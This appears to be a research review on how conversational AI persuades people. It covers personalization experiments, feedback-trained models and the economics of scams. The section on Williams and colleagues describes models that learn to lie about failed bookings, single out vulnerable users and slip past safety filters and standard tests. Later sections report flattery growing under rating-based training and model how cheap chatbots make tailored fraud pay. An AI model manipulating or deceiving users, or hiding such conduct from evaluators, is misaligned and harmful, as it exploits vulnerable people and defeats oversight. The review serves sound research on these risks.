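Only GPT-4 with a profile clearly beat the human opponents, but the profile's contribution is the difference between the two GPT-4 rows, an increase of about 49 percent in the odds (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487). The original paper called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (p = 0.07), so the profile may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

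Human opponents who had the same six facts did no better than those without them. The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of the three stages of the debate. With so little room, picking the right argument may have mattered more than it would in an ordinary chat.

Pooling earlier studies doesn't settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero (0.02 on a scale equivalent to Cohen's d), but about three quarters of the variation between estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. Only one of the 12 estimates involved a personalized AI, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates. Five used GPT-3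 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is a poor guide to current systems.

Hölbling and colleagues also found that the choice of model, the format of the exchange and the subject together explained 82 percent of the variation between studies, although none was significant alone. With only 12 estimates, an analysis with several predictors can fit closely by chance.

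### What a profile adds in 77,000 conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The model argued for one of 707 positions, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

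They tried three methods of personalization:

1. Prompting: they gave the model the person's initial rating and the person's own written explanation of it.
2. Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on conversations labeled with each participant's rating, explanation and nine demographic and political details.
3. Reward modeling: they trained a second model to predict which reply would most persuade a person with given details. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction.

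Personalization increased attitude change by an average of 0.43 percentage points across all methods and studies (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), about 5 percent of the 8.5-point change that conversations produced without it. No personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. Other changes to the AI increased attitude change considerably more.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 pp |
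| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 pp |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Reward modeling for persuasion, on two open-source models | 2.32 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, in place of an older one | 3.50 pp |

The small gain from prompting is surprising because the AI received people's reasons in their own words, not just their age or party. One explanation is that an AI without those reasons could learn much the same thing from the first message or two. If so, the profile would only save the AI from having to ask, and its small benefit would not mean that a person's reasons are unimportant.

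Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their result supports theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. However, the gain may instead be small because the AI is bad at working out who needs which message. If an AI chooses for each person between two approaches that work equally well on average, the return to tailoring is about 0.4 × r × s. Here s is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between the two approaches' effects, and r is the correlation between the AI's guess about that difference and its true value. A gain of 0.43 pp fits small differences between people and fairly good guesses (s = 2 pp and r = 0.54) as well as it fits large differences and very poor guesses (s = 10 pp and r = 0.11), so the two explanations are hard to separate.

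### What a conversation adds

In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o (a difference of 2.9 percentage points) and 52 percent more persuasive for GPT-4.5 (3.6 percentage points). But in the smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues, conversation had no clear advantage over a generic message.

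The gain from conversation could come from fitting replies to the person, but it could also come from the conversation being longer than a short message. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns, so people encountered more arguments and spent longer thinking about the issue. A better test would compare live conversation with reading a transcript of the AI's conversation with somebody else who started with a similar opinion. The transcript would contain as much information but wouldn't respond to the reader.

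Even without that test, the static messages suggest that tailoring within a conversation accounts for at most about a third of its effect, unless conversation also has drawbacks that hide part of its benefit. These messages could not respond to their readers, yet they achieved about 71 percent of the conversation's effect for GPT-4o and 66 percent for GPT-4.5.

The most effective instructions were the least personal. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies, and telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgment and invites people to reflect on their experiences.

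Strategies that produced more claims a fact-checker could verify or refute also persuaded more people. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across experimental conditions. The researchers randomized the instructions and models but not the number of claims, so some other feature of fact-filled conversations could be responsible.

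### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of increasingly skilled people. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The study again measured agreement with a British policy position on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

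| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among crowd workers | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. This coaching made them write more and use more facts, but it didn't clearly make them more persuasive.

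The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, give or take 1.6.

This result helps separate the effect of volume from that of tailoring. The restricted AI could still respond to everything people said, and its conversations had about as many turns as before. But it sent roughly 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900, and made about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 pp, or about 30 percent. That loss must come from the shorter or slower replies. Tailoring could account for much of the remaining 70 percent, and human debaters can tailor their arguments too.

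Participants' ratings also suggest that information contributed to the AI's persuasiveness. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their sense of being understood by only 7. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

Human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on personal methods (stories, their partner's values or open questions) than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so those who picked stories may have had fewer facts to offer.

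### What a steady lead over humans means

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the AI's lead depended on whom it was talking to. They divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 overlapping subgroups. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points.

Two of the 14 characteristics predicted the size of the lead after correction for multiple tests. The lead was 8.7 pp among people who initially disagreed fairly strongly with the position and 3.7 pp among those who already leaned toward it, perhaps because people who already leaned toward it had less room to move. It was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp compared with 5.4 pp).

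These figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not how far it moved people, so a steady lead across groups is not evidence that everyone is equally susceptible. For example, if the AI moved young people by 20 pp and old people by 8 pp, while humans moved them by 14 pp and 2 pp, the AI's lead would be 6 pp in both groups even though the young were much easier to persuade.

It does, however, bear on fit. If the AI and the human persuaders take the place of two messages in the four-term sum, the AI's lead with person i is

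lead = (a_AI − a_human) + (g_AI,i − g_human,i).

The person's susceptibility, b_i, drops out of the AI's lead over human persuaders, as it does from the return to tailoring. The lead varies little between groups, which suggests that few measured traits make someone a much better target for an AI than for a person, or the reverse. As with other tests for interactions, small differences could have gone undetected. Someone choosing between an AI and a human persuader for text conversations could still use the AI for almost every group.

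The AI also had an advantage in a separate experiment that tested behavior, in which 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, so it again used a standard approach that did not depend on a profile.

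In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4 points. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

### Personal details in everyday advice

A profile may help less in political conversations, because the same arguments about a policy can matter to many different people. Personal circumstances should matter more in financial advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 American investors, who ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that were about equally attractive and assigned the AI a ranking to argue for before the discussion, regardless of the participant's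 own.

The experiment varied two kinds of personalization independently. With style personalization, the AI adapted its tone and reply length to the person's personality. With context personalization, it tied every reply to the person's values and to a fact about their life, such as occupation, income or household. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

With context, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, and the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Style raised that share from 40.8 to 53.3 percent, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and style had no detectable effect on movement toward the AI's ranking.

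Neither kind of personalization changed how correct, trustworthy or likeable people found the AI, so these ratings are a poor way to tell whether an adviser is steering people. People who received context personalization reported feeling more influenced, so they were partly aware of the influence.

Two details make the context effect look smaller. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and context did not change how far these ratings moved toward the AI's preference. When two companies are nearly tied, a slight influence can reverse their order while hardly changing the ratings, just as small personal differences determine how people read an ambiguous digit. Some of the extra ranking changes also did not bring people closer to the AI's recommendation.

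The comparison was demanding, however, because even the AI without either kind of personalization had seen the participant's ranking and reasons. Facts about the person's life therefore added something beyond those reasons. The study did not include an AI that used somebody else's details, so it is unclear whether the details worked because they suited the person or because mentioning any personal fact makes people pay more attention.

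Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found the opposite in a different setting. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. An AI then argued that the experts were exaggerating. Some participants got explanations framed in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, some got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis, some got both, and some got neither.

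The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Personal context alone and warmth alone each reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Decisions did not differ detectably between groups. In each group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

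Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references may have diluted the argument. A comparison between flood sensors and a nurse's monitors, for example, makes an answer longer without giving any reason to doubt the experts. Dilution can't explain the whole pattern, because the context lengthened the warm assistant's answers just as much without making it less persuasive. The researchers think personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral tone. All three effects on persuasion were only moderately significant, so this pattern needs replication.

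The two studies are compatible if a profile helps only when it is relevant to the decision. Income and age are good reasons to prefer a safer or riskier investment, while a hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Yazan and colleagues also describe political experiments by Lin and colleagues that show why studies of tailoring need an untailored comparison. In the first three experiments, every participant got a personalized chatbot, and a later analysis found personalization to be the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference between that group and the personalized one.

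### One AI in three countries

Most of these experiments took place in Britain or the United States. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also included India. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people on public policy, investments and health supplements. A third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with the AI, which had a hidden goal. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. They recorded changes in belief and whether participants took actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

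People's responses differed between countries on every measure and every subject, and India usually stood apart from the other two. These differences aren't strong evidence against universal exploits, because the comparison combined people who had talked with the AI and people who had only read the cards. Suppose 40 percent of Indian participants donate after talking with the AI and 35 percent after reading the cards, while the British figures are 20 and 15 percent. Indians donate much more often, but the AI adds 5 percentage points to the donation rate in both countries. The reported tests can't distinguish this case from one in which the AI works better in India.

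The subject of the conversation did matter. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, the AI without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held, so conversation is not always better than a fixed message. Part of the difference may be due to the health cards, which presented the arguments as reviews by other people and were unusually persuasive.

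The manipulative tactics added little. When the researchers told the AI to use them, they appeared in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8 percent otherwise. Yet the AI changed beliefs and behavior on that subject about equally often with and without the instruction. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, but this is only a correlation, and the AI may have turned to such appeals when people resisted.

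### True and false claims

Claims may not have to be true to persuade people. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the unrestricted chatbot promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them, even though its claims were far less accurate when it was promoting them. In the first study, an automated fact-check rated 26.5 percent of its claims clearly false when it argued for the theories, compared with 11.8 percent when it argued against them. People still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

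In the debates with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that participants could hardly tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims than a model given the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Political issues usually have enough true arguments on both sides to fill a conversation.

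Costello and colleagues' instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the chatbot's success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds. It hardly changed the number of checkable claims about the theory, which averaged 12.0 per conversation with the instruction and 12.6 without it, counting both directions of argument. Accuracy may have mattered so much because most conspiracy theories have little true evidence behind them. Making many claims is therefore not enough, because the claims also have to support the conclusion, and an AI arguing for something false can often manage that only by inventing evidence.

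The false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first study, a second conversation rebutting the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level.

Participants discussed theories they had named themselves, so every conversation was tailored to the person to some degree. Without an untailored comparison, the results can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

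### Universal lever or poor tailoring

This evidence could mean that a large supply of relevant claims persuades most people, largely regardless of who they are. It could also mean that people differ a great deal in what would persuade them, but current AI systems are bad at using those differences.

The reward model in the 2025 experiments is the best evidence against blaming personalization's small gains on poor tailoring. It learned from records of how far real people's views had moved and from those people's personal details, not from stereotypes about what conservatives or pensioners like. Personalization still added less than 1 percentage point. But the model could choose only among a dozen or so replies to the same instructions, and these may have been very similar. A system that chose between entirely different lines of argument would benefit more from knowing the person.

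The investment study supports the explanation that the tailoring was poor, since details relevant to the decision made a visible difference there. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also reject the conclusion that AI can't benefit from personalization, although their own experiment found no gain from it.

The two readings can also both be true, because making more claims can have the same effect as tailoring them. Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person.

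The last possibility would make a profile nearly useless even if people differed greatly. In the earlier example with three messages and three groups, the best single message moved people by 5 pp, and perfect tailoring moved them by 7 pp. Suppose a persuader gives everyone all three messages, and each person moves as far as their best message alone would have moved them. The average effect is again 7 pp, and the persuader doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. A long conversation in which an AI makes 37 claims could work much the same way.

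If so, a profile should help most when the AI's replies are short. That would fit the debates in which GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time and the estimated gain from a profile was large, though uncertain. Researchers could test this by varying both reply length and access to a profile in the same experiment. If the profile helped with short replies but not with long ones, the extra text would be replacing tailoring. If it helped with neither, people probably differ little in the ways that a profile can reveal. The test would cover only short profiles and single conversations, and a system that remembers a person for months has far more information to use.

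## Systems that adapt to each person's reactions

A system that remembers a person can try something, observe the reaction, update its estimate of what works on that person, and try again. Recommender systems already learn this way. For example, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed recommender whose developers trained it on users' reactions, which raised watch time by about 0.6 percent. Trying something to see how a person reacts is called exploration, and *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) compares it to randomization in a medical trial.

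### How many reactions it takes

Suppose a fitness app sends each user one of two reminders every day. For half the users, reminder A works 60 percent of the time and B works 40 percent. For the other half, the rates are reversed, and no questionnaire can tell the two halves apart. Each reminder works half the time on average, so comparing the averages, or comparing men with women, would show no difference.

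The app can still learn from one user's reactions. It counts a vote for A whenever A works or B fails, and a vote for B otherwise. Each vote is right 60 percent of the time, and the app follows the majority.

| Reactions observed | Chance of picking the better reminder | Success rate of the next reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 9 | 73% | 55% |
| 25 | 85% | 57% |
| 65 | 95% | 59% |

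The number of reactions needed depends on the size of the fit effect. If one reminder worked 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, three reactions would be enough to identify the better one 97 percent of the time. If they worked 55 and 45 percent of the time, it would take about 270 reactions to identify the better one 95 percent of the time.

The loop therefore works best on reactions that people give often, such as clicks, replies and ratings. It is much less useful for a vote or a decision about life savings, which may provide only one observation. A system can partly make up for this by learning from other people. If thousands of earlier users who replied in a certain way turned out to prefer A, one such reply from a new user is evidence that they prefer A too.

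### Training on users who reward bad behavior

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this kind of learning finds when some users reward harmful replies. They used simulated users and repeated four steps:

1. A small language model with ordinary safety training, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked with the simulated users.
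2. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers took the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.
4. They retrained the model on these examples, and continued until the ratings stopped rising.

In a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, Williams and colleagues created four settings in which users discussed a harmful habit as if with a therapist, tried to book something through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. At first, every user's feedback rewarded bad behavior by the model. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the dangers of risky choices and agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another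 family, Gemma-2, learned similar behavior.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The model saw a short background note on each user. Some notes implied that the user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and others implied that the user made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group was 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

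The model could learn to target vulnerable users even when the cue didn't describe gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in the person's favorite color, and the model learned even faster. In another version, the model started with identical information about both groups, so it could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent with the others.

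However, targeting is easier when users are evenly split between vulnerable and not. If a harmful reply gains as much in ratings from a vulnerable user as it loses from anyone else, it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. With an even split, any informative cue is enough. If only 2 percent of users are vulnerable, the initial odds are 49 to 1 against, so a cue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. The background notes could meet this threshold because the researchers had written them to separate the groups. The 2 percent result therefore shows that training can produce targeting when the cue is clear, but not that real conversations provide such a cue. Several weak cues could also be enough, such as four independent signs that are each three times as common among vulnerable users.

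### Why safeguards and tests missed it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behavior. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data.

In the second, another AI model removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

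Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores were the same as before. Adding safety examples improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully. An average over ordinary test questions reveals little about behavior that appears only with a few users.

These results show that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would. The researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and what those users rewarded, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The main models were also small and dated from 2024. Testing the same training on real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically.

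### Feedback from real people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a less risky form of training on real people's preferences. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each participant talked with four versions of a language model without knowing which was which, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Version | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
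|---|---|
| Given a written profile of the participant | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | +4.3 |
| Trained on the ratings with a code for each person | +5.8 |

Knowing who gave which rating thus accounted for only a quarter of the best version's improvement, or about 1.5 points. More feedback might have increased this part, since the original data contained about 46 ratings per person, spread over different subjects. The profile's poor result was largely due to shorter replies.

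Training on ratings also increased flattery and excessive agreement by half a point on a 10-point scale. Among replies of similar length, each additional point on that scale was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher. Training on real feedback thus strengthened a behavior that people reward on average. This doesn't show that the model misled anyone, because ratings measure what people like.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulation reproduced the overall popularity of the four versions almost perfectly. But when it held its own conversations, it picked each participant's favorite only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their stated favorite 69 percent of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for finding shared effects but poor for finding fit effects.

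User feedback on deployed chatbots has similar problems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. Users tended to give favorable ratings to conversations that a classifier flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because they could distort the user's beliefs. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show whether users would have preferred a different reply.

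*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a production chatbot often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups can learn to favor flattery. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies. By contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes continual training on real conversations, including each user's long-term history.

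None of these studies tested whether training on real users' feedback makes a model single out vulnerable people. The behavior they found, such as flattery, appeals to many users.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

A chatbot can also adapt through memory, without further training. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered nothing between days, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had completed.

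Most of the changes came from repeated use. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Personalization had no detectable effect on these trends.

In the transcripts, the number of personal disclosures rose by about 0.25 a day with the chatbot that remembered conversations and by 0.16 a day with the one that didn't. Over the five days, disclosures averaged 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People may therefore reveal slightly more to a chatbot that remembers them without noticing that they do.

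Personalization initially made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, so the instructions to personalize may have caused that group's lower score. The questionnaire group partly caught up during the week. In a separate task at the end, neither personalized group accepted more of the AI's impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory.

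These chatbots used what they knew about people, but nobody trained them to increase closeness, disclosure or advice-taking. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a system that keeps whatever behavior raises one of those measures.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

People also react physically during a conversation, sometimes in ways they don't mean to communicate. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. Each person had four conversations, and in two of them the chatbot received measures of their heart rate and pupil size after every turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

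Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.8 out of 7 with sensing and 2.3 without it. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07), so the true effect on attitudes could be tiny. After the disclosure, sensing's advantage in the persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. The order of the conversations could also explain that drop, because the disclosure always came halfway through.

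It is unclear whether the chatbot's success depended on interpreting each person's reactions correctly. The sensing condition added both the measurements and the instructions to adapt. It also made the chatbot ask fewer questions. With sensing, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without it. A more assertive style might persuade most people regardless of their heart rate. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's measurements.

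### How much a person's writing reveals

Current models can infer some traits from text quite well. An early study, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), found that language models could guess attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit profiles with up to 85 percent accuracy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined the ChatGPT logs of 212 Indian users. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for gender and 0.78 for education, but only 0.54 for age and 0.52 for voting preference. On average, 12 percent of a log was enough to identify gender.

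Personality is harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations designed to reveal their personality. The model's estimates correlated with a standard questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes a larger study of 600 people, in which the correlation averaged about 0.44 when the chatbot's goal was to assess personality. The estimates were worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

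A correlation of 0.44 is not much help in finding a small minority. If vulnerable users were the top 2 percent on some trait, and a model flagged the 2 percent with the highest estimated scores, only about one in seven flagged users would be vulnerable, well short of the one in two needed in the earlier example.

Writing can also reveal things that its author tries to keep private. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants the records of fictional users, including signs of one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes. The assistants then wrote routine messages, such as hotel requests, under instructions to protect the user's privacy. GPT-6.1-Sol never named the attribute, but another model could sometimes infer it. That model read five of the assistant's messages separately and made three guesses for each. It identified the attribute at least once in 25 percent of cases,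 after subtracting the rate for messages written without the sensitive records. For Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was about 16 percent.

The experiments with profiles suggest that even a correctly inferred trait may be a poor guide to what will persuade someone. Training on users' reactions can avoid this problem by linking any visible cue directly to what users reward, as it did with favorite colors.

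### What training finds with and without identity cues

When a system can't tell its judges apart, training favors the message with the best average rating, which is the one with the largest a_m in the four-term sum. When the system has cues about who is judging, training can instead favor the message with the largest a_m + g_im for each kind of person, to the extent that the cues distinguish them.

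Suppose a flattering reply raises the ratings of 2 percent of users by 5 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. Giving it to everyone would lower the average rating by 2.84 points, so training would eliminate it if the system had no cues to tell users apart. If a cue perfectly identified the 2 percent, the system could give the reply only to them. That would raise the average by 0.1 points, and training could reinforce it.

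Anonymity eliminates this reply only because other people dislike it. If the other 98 percent didn't care, giving the reply to everyone would also raise the average by 0.1 points. Training against anonymous judges therefore favors universal exploits, but it can still keep tricks that work on a few people and don't bother the rest.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. But when raters hold their own conversations with the model, what they write provides cues about them, so removing names and profiles is not enough to prevent personalized tricks. Even the pooled training in Kirk and colleagues' experiment could have been partly personalized, since people with different preferences tend to ask different questions.

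### How to tell which kind of exploit training has found

Two tests would help distinguish universal from personalized exploits. In a swap test, researchers keep the request the same and change only the cues about who is asking. In a transfer test, they show replies that the system produced for one person to other people who make the same request.

| Replies change with the cues | Replies work equally well on other people | What training has probably found |
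|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A universal exploit |
| Yes | Yes | A universal exploit with varied wording |
| Yes | No | Personalized exploits |
| No | No | One exploit that works only on some people |

The swap test alone can mislead, because a system may change its wording for each person without making it more effective, as GPT-4 did with many of its tailored political messages. The transfer test needs to include people of similar susceptibility, because otherwise a difference in susceptibility could look like fit.

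A third test would be to train two copies of a system, one with the correct cues and one with the cues shuffled among users. If both became equally manipulative and equally successful, the cues would not have mattered. Any advantage the first copy had would show how much the correct cues helped.

Outsiders usually can't retrain a company's model, but they can study its conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real transcripts from GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how each responds to vulnerable users, and compares the results across groups of users and weeks of use. This comparison can reveal differences in treatment, but they may arise because the groups wrote different things, so finding the cause still requires a swap test. The test also has to include the cue the system learned. For example, a test that never mentions color would miss a model that targets people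 who like red.

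## The costs of mass and tailored deception

A scammer can send everyone the same message or pay extra to fit one to each target. Which earns more depends on prices as well as on how people respond. Let v be the average profit from one success, p_u the share of people who fall for a single message sent to all, and p_t the share who fall for a tailored one. Tailoring costs an extra c for each target, including the many who never respond. It changes the expected profit per target from p_u·v to p_t·v − c, so it pays when

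c < (p_t − p_u)·v.

In an invented example, a success is worth $1,000, the common message fools 0.1 percent of people, and a tailored one fools 2 percent. The threshold for the extra cost of tailoring is then 0.019 × $1,000 = $19 per target. Paying someone $50 to research and write to each target would lose $30 per target. Software that did the same work for 10 cents would earn $19.90 per target, compared with $1 from the common message.

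If tailoring doesn't raise the success rate of a deception, it isn't worth doing, however little it costs. The political experiments found mostly small gains from tailoring, but they measured attitudes, while the evidence on deception covers behavior, mainly clicks on links and money lost to fraud.

### Rare victims and absurd stories

Before language models, tailoring a deception took human labor. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the consequences in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). A mass attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk about the paper, notes that sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attacker has to work on each person, so the attack reaches far fewer people and must earn more from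 each one. In the invented example, $50 of labor pays only if a success is worth more than about $2,630.

Herley argues that targeted attackers need value to be highly concentrated in a few victims and visible. If a few people are worth far more than the rest, working on anyone else lowers the attacker's average return. If the attacker can't tell who those few are, most of the effort is wasted. A company's finance director is a good target because she can authorize large payments and her job title is public.

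This helps explain why many careless people escape harm, since most attacks never reach them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that someone could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. The name may occasionally be valuable, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

Mass attacks can also require labor, because someone has to deal with the people who reply. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), treats those who reply but never pay as false positives. A far-fetched story about African riches leads most people to delete the email. The few who answer are unusually gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who would back out later.

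The next example, also invented, compares a believable email with an absurd one. Each goes to a million people, and each victim pays $1,000.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 100 |
| Eventual victims | 20 | 15 |
| Profit if each reply takes $20 of work | −$20,000 | $13,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes 10 cents of computing | $19,800 | $14,990 |

The absurd email finds fewer victims but is still the better choice when people handle the replies. Once a chatbot can handle them, the believable email is better. It brings in 1,900 more replies and five more victims, so it is more profitable whenever handling a reply costs less than about $2.63.

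Cheap conversation therefore removes the scammer's reason to put off skeptical people. More of them will receive plausible approaches, and some will fall for them. Cheap conversation also makes rarer kinds of victims worth looking for. In Herley's analysis, a tenfold drop in the density of potential victims can reduce the number a scammer finds a thousandfold, because false positives use up the profits. The number found should fall much less steeply when false positives cost almost nothing.

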